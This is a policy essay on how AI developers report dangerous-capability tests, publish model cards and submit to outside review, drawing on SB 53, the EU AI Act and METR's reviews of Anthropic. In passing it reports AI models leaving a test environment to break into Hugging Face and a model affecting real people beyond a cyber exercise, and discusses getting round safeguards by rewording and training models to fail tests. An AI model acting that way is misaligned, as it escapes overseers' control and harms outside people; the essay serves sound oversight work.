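For each serious risk, a regulator or standard-setter should specify a reference method that gives every developer the same tasks, harness, number of attempts and budget. The developer should publish its score under that method beside the highest score that it or an outside tester has obtained, and explain the gap. Carbon inventories similarly include two electricity totals. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the developer would publish 62.7 and 99.9 percent together. The reference score is better for comparing models, and the highest score is better for judging what a determined attacker might achieve.

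Each score needs a list of the conditions behind it:

- the exact model version and which safeguards were on
- the tools, prompts and any extra training
- the number of attempts and how the developer counted success
- the limits on time, computing and cost
- the model's starting access and any human help
- any runs left out, and any known faults in the test

If a fault could change the conclusion, the developer should repeat the test without it or state plainly that it has not done so.

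The developer should also give the number of tasks and runs and a range for the result. "12 of 12" is more useful than "100 percent", and adding that the true rate could be below 80 percent is more useful still. Reed and colleagues mention that the Claude Opus 4 report includes a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If those were a random sample of possible questions, a score near 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

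Capability and safeguards need separate figures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a developer combined such refusal rates with capability scores for two invented models:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks completed with safeguards off | 40% | 100% |
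| Test requests that get past the safeguards | 41% | 8.5% |
| Net figure (the two multiplied) | 16.4% | 8.5% |

The net figure falls by almost half, even though the newer model would be far more dangerous if someone found a reliable way around its safeguards or stole it and removed them. Companies created a similar problem when they subtracted forest credits from their emissions.

The net figure also doesn't account for repeated requests. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, ten rewordings would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might stop an attacker before the tenth try because it monitors accounts it considers high-risk. The developer should therefore measure the remaining risk by attacking all the safeguards together, including account monitoring, and report the result beside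 the capability score.

When a test changes, the developer should run both the old and new versions for at least one release, and test the previous model on the new version. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If its predecessor had scored 70 percent on the old version, a report comparing that 70 with the 39 would make it look as if hacking ability had nearly halved.

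Removing tasks can have the same effect. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a model scores 100 percent on one task and 65 percent on each of four others, its average is 72 percent. Without the first task, the average falls to 65 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Ageing tests and training to the test

The main objection to a common reference method is that AI tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved AISI's hardest network, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin.

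A reference method can remain useful despite this if it fixes the procedure and lets the tasks change. The standard-setter could keep the harness, the counting rules and the budget, add harder tasks each year, and use the tasks shared between versions to link the results. Time and cost also remain informative after every run succeeds, as they did for the two Astra models. The budget is hard to fix because the same money buys more computing each year as prices fall. A fixed sum of money probably reflects an attacker's position better than a fixed amount of computing, but reporting results at several budgets would be better than either.

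Developers may also train their models to do well on a test everyone uses. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ExploitBench scores might partly reflect this, though the newer flaws could simply be harder to exploit. For a dangerous capability, a developer may instead be tempted to train a model to fail or refuse the known tasks and then report a reassuringly low score. Keeping most tasks secret and replacing them regularly makes both kinds of training harder. That requires someone other than the developer to hold the tasks, and it makes an outside reviewer's access more important. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example would still let readers see what a private test measures.

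Fully disclosing elicitation methods could also help attackers, especially if a cheap harness can make a weak model perform as well as the best ones. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body and publish its statement about them. A public report could then give the score and the type of harness but omit the code.

The cost of extra runs is a weaker objection, because twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's network would cost about $2,000 at the median price. Building a realistic network with outside security experts presumably costs far more, so developers have good reason to share one reference test instead of each building their own.

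## What model cards and risk reports cover and leave out

Good rules for reporting test scores don't help if a developer publishes nothing about the model. For most of the history of model cards, developers chose which models got a card, when to publish it and which risks to cover. New laws limit those choices, but they still let a developer tell the public nothing about a model that only its own staff use.

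### From two pages to more than a hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that a model come with a one- or two-page document describing its intended use, test data and limits. They were mainly concerned about models that work well on average but badly for some groups of people, so they wanted developers to break down results by characteristics such as age. One of their examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

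Model cards grew longer because general-purpose models have far more uses than a smile detector. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 had about 60 pages, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had about 120. The longer cards added tests for dangerous capabilities, but developers could still choose not to publish a card.

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each used a label of its own choosing to put a widely available model outside its reporting boundary, at least for a time. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

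### What two scoring studies found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the newest edition of the main transparency ranking. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their flagship models, from training data and computing to effects after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

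The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies in 2025, so the two averages measure different things. Google's emissions totals have the same problem. A better sign of decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them.

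The table below combines the index with *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That report compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The models in the table come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Developer | Model scored | Change in score since 2024 | Main risks in its framework |
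|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | −5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | o3 | −14 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | −6 | As for Anthropic, plus manipulation and misalignment |
| Meta | Llama 4 | −29 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Newly scored | Malicious use; loss of control |
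| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Newly scored | Not among the twelve |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Newly scored | Not among the twelve |

Two developers can therefore test for different dangers and each report that a model passed every check in its own framework. Scores on the index also reflect openness in general, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest or best tested.

These models are now old, and some reporting has improved since, judging by Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. For Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, the 2025 results are probably still the best systematic evidence.

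*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 51 percent. As a hypothetical example of the calculation, if one company scores 60 and 0 percent on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0 and 40, their averages are 30 and 20, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 50. Much of what is missing from one framework therefore already exists in another. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest for governance, where the best practices together scored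 75 percent and the median was 20.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had committed to in writing, so a company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly. The scoring criteria follow a risk management proposal whose lead author is also on the scoring team, and other experts might weight them differently. Their most useful finding for disclosure, that some companies had weakened commitments between versions, doesn't depend on the weights. Without a change log and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible revision or a retreat from the commitment.

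Standard lists of risks could also help. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted developers, and a company may manage a risk it never mentions. Still, when companies choose which risks to discuss, a reader can't tell whether an omitted risk is small or was never assessed.

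### What the law makes developers publish

SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) share much of their wording. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the table, an operation is a single calculation made during training.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
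|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any provider of such a model |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new or substantially modified model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
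| Timing | At or before release to third parties | Same | Full model report to the EU's AI Office by market release |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summary to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | No public report |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
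| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both US states, the developer must describe and justify each redaction where it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Smaller frontier developers must disclose only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. New York's regulator can consider additional publication requirements, so it could adopt a common format without a new law.

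Under the EU rules, officials get more information than the public does. The law firm Kennedys explains that developers prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and give separate information to companies that build products on their models. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models with systemic risk but not the finished AI systems built on them.

It isn't clear that SB 53 would have applied to both of the 2025 cases. The "experimental" label would not have exempted Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model was available to the public. OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would not have mattered either, because the legal test is the amount of computing used in training. But companies withhold that figure more often than most other facts, so outsiders might not have been able to tell whether either model was over the threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency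 to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

### Six gaps at the boundary

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That definition is enough to resolve most of the difficult cases. In the table, fine-tuning means extra training on specialised material, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and alter.

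| Case | Public report under SB 53? | What readers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff use the model | No | The developer's most capable model |
| Selected customers use it | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | A long "evaluation" with many users |
| The developer updates it | Only if the change is substantial, by the developer's criteria | Small changes that add up |
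| A customer fine-tunes it | No, unless the customer itself used more than 10²⁶ operations | Weakened safeguards |
| Others copy an open-weight model | Once, when the developer releases it | Altered versions |
| A customer builds a product on it | No | New tools and uses |

Small model updates can add up to a large change without prompting a new model card, just as small changes in emissions can add up without meeting the threshold for restating a company's base year. Suppose a model completes 40 percent of a set of attack tasks, and five updates each add 4 percentage points. The developer might reasonably consider each update minor, but after the fifth the model completes 60 percent. Developers should therefore compare each updated model with the one described in the last full card, rather than the version before it.

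Customers' products resemble scope 3 emissions, since the developer influences them without controlling them. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a shop that use the same image model. The hospital might miss cancers on darker skin, while the shop might accept fraudulent returns. The developer can't test for every such use, but it can state how many customers have access with weaker safeguards, or how often people have downloaded an open-weight model.

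Internal models are the most serious gap. Stanford Law School (2025) reports that an August 2025 version of SB 53 still called for publishing internal-use assessments. Later amendments made those assessments confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law, SB 53, did not apply. A European politician who had helped write the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

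OpenAI then called on California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In December, a California bill called the Assure Act proposed extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. OpenAI's proposal concerned monitoring models, which is a separate duty from telling the public that they exist.

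### An alleged breach and the first EU requests

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI released the model without them. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework.

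OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, and the dispute was partly over whether the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability and should have clarified the rule before the release. No penalty appears to have followed.

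Whoever was right, the case shows a weakness in the law. A plan that says "we may consider further safeguards, as appropriate" is much harder to break than one that says "we will apply safeguard X above score Y". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A legal duty to follow the plan can so encourage vague plans, unless the law also specifies what a plan must contain.

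The EU has stronger powers but has only begun to use them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither step is a finding that a company broke the law.

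### Rules for model cards

The carbon disputes over boundaries and changed totals point to five requirements:

1. Each large developer publishes a register of all its models in significant use, including internal ones, and updates it every three months. The register works like an inventory, so a reader can see which models have no card.
2. The developer names every exclusion, estimates its size and gives a reason. Size has two parts: the share of the company's computing spent running the excluded models, and how their capabilities compare with those of the strongest listed model.
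3. A card is due when anyone outside the company, apart from a limited group of testers, can first use the model. For an internal model, it is due within 30 days of first significant use. That is the day when more than 100 staff have access, or when the model can change code or run experiments without a person approving each step.
4. Every card has the same core fields in the same order. If the developer has not tested for a listed risk, it writes "not tested".
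5. A dated log records each change to a card or framework. If a threshold or method changes, the developer recalculates earlier results and shows the old and new versions together.

The 100-person limit is arbitrary, but a fixed number is harder to stretch than a word such as "experimental". The third rule would require companies to disclose internal models much earlier than SB 53 does. If staff start relying on a model on 1 March and the company starts selling it on 1 September, the card would be due by 31 March, while SB 53 requires a public report only in September.

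An invented developer, Northlight, might publish this register for 30 September 2026:

| Model | Users | First significant use | Share of computing | Card published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen 4 | Public | 3 February | 81% | 3 February |
| Lumen 4 Secure | 40 selected customers | 12 May | 6% | 12 May |
| N7 | 900 staff | 20 June | 11% | 18 July |
| Excluded: 14 prototypes | Small research teams | None | 2% | None; all scored below Lumen 4 in a short screening test |

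The core of N7's card might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and origin | N7, version 3; further training of Lumen 4 |
| Access | Can change company code and start experiments without approval |
| Cyberattack test, reference method | 7 of 12 runs |
| Cyberattack test, highest score | 11 of 12 runs (Lumen 4: 5 of 12; Lumen 4 Secure: 7 of 12) |
| Biological weapons test | Not tested; due by 15 October |
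| Framework threshold | Above the level that requires stronger security; in place since 20 June |
| Outside testing | One group, ten days, safeguards off |
| Withheld | 1 of 14 test results, for security reasons; the regulator has the full text |
| Change log | 1 September: threshold for stronger security raised from 50% to 70%. N7 (92%) is above both. Lumen 4 Secure (58%) was above the old threshold and is below the new one |

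Northlight's model cards cover models that account for 87 percent of its computing. The other 13 percent includes N7, its most capable model. Without the register, a reader might consider the cards nearly complete. A percentage limit on exclusions, like the one in the GHG Protocol's draft, would therefore not be enough for AI. A developer should not be able to exclude any model that outperforms its strongest listed model on a dangerous capability.

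The log also shows that the new threshold exempted Lumen 4 Secure from a security requirement. Northlight may have had a good reason for the change, such as evidence that the old threshold was too cautious. SB 53 already requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but it doesn't require the developer to show which models the change affects.

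A risk report could then start from the register. It should cover every model listed there and state which ones its evidence comes from. If Northlight's argument relied on tests of Lumen 4, readers would know that the argument might not hold for N7.

### Flexibility, secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to want room for judgement. Microsoft says its framework uses qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while methods for assessing risk are still immature. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the same problem for lawmakers, who can entrench bad policy if they write rules too early but leave people exposed if they wait too long. The concern is reasonable, though some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

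This objection mostly does not apply to the five rules, because they let developers set and change their own thresholds and only require them to show each change and its effects. The core fields, however, would need regular revision, and if the standard-setter revised them too slowly, every card could describe outdated risks.

The need for secrecy is a harder problem. California's legislature found that publishing assessments of internal use could threaten public safety. Thieves would learn from a register which model is worth stealing, and rivals would learn how far ahead a developer is. A rival that learned of N7's score might cut its own testing short to catch up. The card can omit training methods and use a code name, but publishing the score would still carry some of this risk.

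As a compromise, the developer could disclose that the model exists, who has access to it and whether it is more capable than any model already released, but give the exact scores only to the regulator until release. Readers would still know when the public cards leave out the strongest model. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for models already on sale, since rivals and attackers can test those themselves.

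Governor Kathy Hochul of New York objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A fixed list of fields would address that complaint better than a general duty to be transparent. Both US laws accept a model card as the required report, so a developer could satisfy them with one document.

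The transparency index offers some evidence that cost isn't the main obstacle to disclosure. AI21 Labs and Writer were among its three highest scorers, though they are far smaller than Google or OpenAI. But both sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, so other companies may not choose to disclose as much even if they can afford to.

Compulsory rules could still favour the largest companies. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in August thought OpenAI's call for a stronger law might also hinder its competitors. The $500 million revenue limit protects small developers from most of the work, but it also exempts those with very capable models. A better division would keep the short register and the dangerous-capability scores compulsory for every frontier developer, and require the longer framework and risk report only from the large ones.

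## Outside review of AI developers' safety claims

A developer writes its own model cards and risk reports, so readers have to trust the developer about anything they can't test themselves. An outside reviewer with access to the company's private information can check some of these claims. The fullest public example is METR's work on Anthropic in 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about risk but repeatedly criticised the evidence for them.

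### What METR saw

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment and the automation of research and development, among other risks. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's access and Anthropic's rights over the text varied a great deal across METR's publications.

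| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Could redact it or block publication |
| Automated R&D review, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information |
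| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use; about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The acceleration assessment was by far the largest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

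For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal risk report. Their best guess was that misalignment risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

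A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities becomes outdated as they improve, so a reader in December should not treat the October verdict as current.

In May, METR (2026) had given a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

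### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November reviews concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must be plausibly due to AI rather than more computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

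In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

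METR estimated that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's combined benchmark index gave a ratio of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

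By these figures, Anthropic's public statement may have been correct. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so if progress had doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. But applying the same 80 percent to the ends of METR's range gives anything from 1.2 to 2.6, so nobody could say confidently whether the true figure was above or below two. Only the private report conveyed that doubt. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

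Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to METR's reviews. In the same week as METR's November reviews, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The change brought its public position close to METR's, but the filing doesn't show that METR's reviews caused it.

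### What readers can check

Anthropic let METR disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. In the acceleration assessment, METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

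Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate and see how much it changes under other assumptions. A second opinion would be most useful on the internal evidence, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, but readers can't examine most of that evidence.

Anthropic said the material was removed because it was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could speed up everyone's. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. People still relied on the assessment's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many to expect powerful AI sooner.

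A report's statement about redactions can also leave readers unaware of omissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR later explains that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details, which it did not flag because it judged them less relevant. Any company could also have left the trial without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn at that stage.

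### Who chose and paid the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR but did not pay it. METR is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. This arrangement avoids the most obvious problem with carbon auditors, which is that they depend on fees from the companies they check.

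But METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything, and that need can influence a reviewer much as a fee can. METR admits that its need for good relationships shaped the four-company trial, including the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges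 notes that accounting rules would generally bar auditors from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about independence is harder to settle. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that a report was "far from adequate". But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in May, October and November. That could mean the risk was low, or that METR is reluctant to contradict a company outright, and outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which.

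Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out new terms on 15 October. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, METR already falls short of this because it relies on access and free computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, which can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

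### How government testing differs

A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has public funding and publishes results under its own name. Its tests of the two Astra models came with a long list of conditions, so readers could judge the results. The tests measured what the models could do, but did not assess whether OpenAI's argument about risk was sound or how its staff used the models internally. AISI still depends on voluntary access, because Britain has no dedicated AI law requiring developers to cooperate.

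Government tests can go wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this in August. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, so readers could compare two accounts of the same events, which they can't do with the redacted evidence behind METR's assessment.

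AISI would not be a fully separate check on METR, because it is one of METR's funders and partners.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside review can mean ten days with a model or eleven weeks inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews, much as accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance.

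| Level | Access | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited private information, much of it supplied by the company; mainly about one system | Depends heavily on the company's own statements | The best existing practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information, covering the company as a whole | Depends less on those statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
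| AAL-3 | Deeper access to systems, staff and decision-making | The auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, the October misalignment review was at most AAL-1, because it relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote. The acceleration assessment was probably closer to AAL-2. Neither could have ruled out deception by the company.

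Several of the proposal's authors work at METR or other organisations that carry out such reviews, so they may benefit from greater demand for audits. The levels measure how deeply an auditor looked, not how well the company did, so an auditor could complete an AAL-2 audit and conclude that the developer is dangerous.

### What the law requires

California's SB 253 will require independent assurance of carbon inventories, but the state's AI law has no equivalent requirement.

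| Rule | Outside review required? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Similar disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Not routinely | The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, for companies that sign it | Outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator |

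The Code's second exception could apply often if qualified evaluators remain scarce. In the United States, companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a promise lets each company choose its reviewer and set the terms of access. The Assure Act, a California bill proposed in December, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies.

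### Rules for verification

1. **The developer neither chooses nor pays the reviewer.** A regulator or independent body assigns one from a list of qualified organisations and pays it from a levy on all large developers, as the Gujarat trial did with pollution auditors. The developer can object to a conflict of interest, but it can't end the reviewer's access before the report is out.
2. **Every review names its level of assurance.** It also lists what the reviewer saw, for how long, and which of the developer's statements it accepted without checking. It gives an expiry date and the changes, such as new tools for the model, that would end its validity sooner.
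3. **Every review states what the developer withheld.** The statement covers material withheld from the reviewer as well as from the public, with a reason for each item. It also gives the direction of the missing evidence, meaning whether it makes the risk look higher or lower. The regulator receives the full text.
4. **The reviewer publishes its disagreements.** It gives one verdict on the conclusion and another on the evidence. The developer may correct facts but not opinions, and it has 30 days to publish a reply. The reviewer announces each review when it starts, so that a company can't leave silently.
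5. **A second reviewer repeats a random one in five reviews.** It sees the same private evidence and writes down its own conclusion before it reads the first reviewer's.

Brundage and colleagues support several safeguards, including standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a supervisory body for these auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

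For N7, the internal model of the invented developer Northlight, the statement might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | N7 poses a low risk of catastrophic harm |
| Reviewer | Assigned by the regulator, paid from the levy |
| Level | AAL-1; ten days with the model; accepted Northlight's account of its monitoring |
| Withheld from the reviewer | Training methods |
| Withheld from the public | 4 of 9 main items, to avoid helping rivals; 3 of the 4 make the risk look higher |
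| Agrees with the conclusion? | Yes, because N7 still fails at long projects without supervision |
| Does the evidence support it? | No; Northlight has not tested N7 for biological weapons |
| Valid until | 31 December, or any major change to N7 |
| Second reviewer | Agrees, but considers the risk moderate if N7 gains new tools |

If the regulator published only the row on the conclusion, N7 would look much safer.

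The repeat checks would work best on facts. A second reviewer would very likely catch a missing survey answer counted as a "no", and could rerun a test, but could not settle every question of judgement. Where two reviewers interpret the evidence differently, readers should see both estimates.

### Too few reviewers, and the risk of leaks

The acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If six developers each needed four reviews of that size a year, the total would be about 660 person-weeks, or 14 full-time people. METR lists 27 technical staff, so one organisation of its size could do all of that work with about half its technical staff. Money doesn't seem to be the main limit at present, as METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

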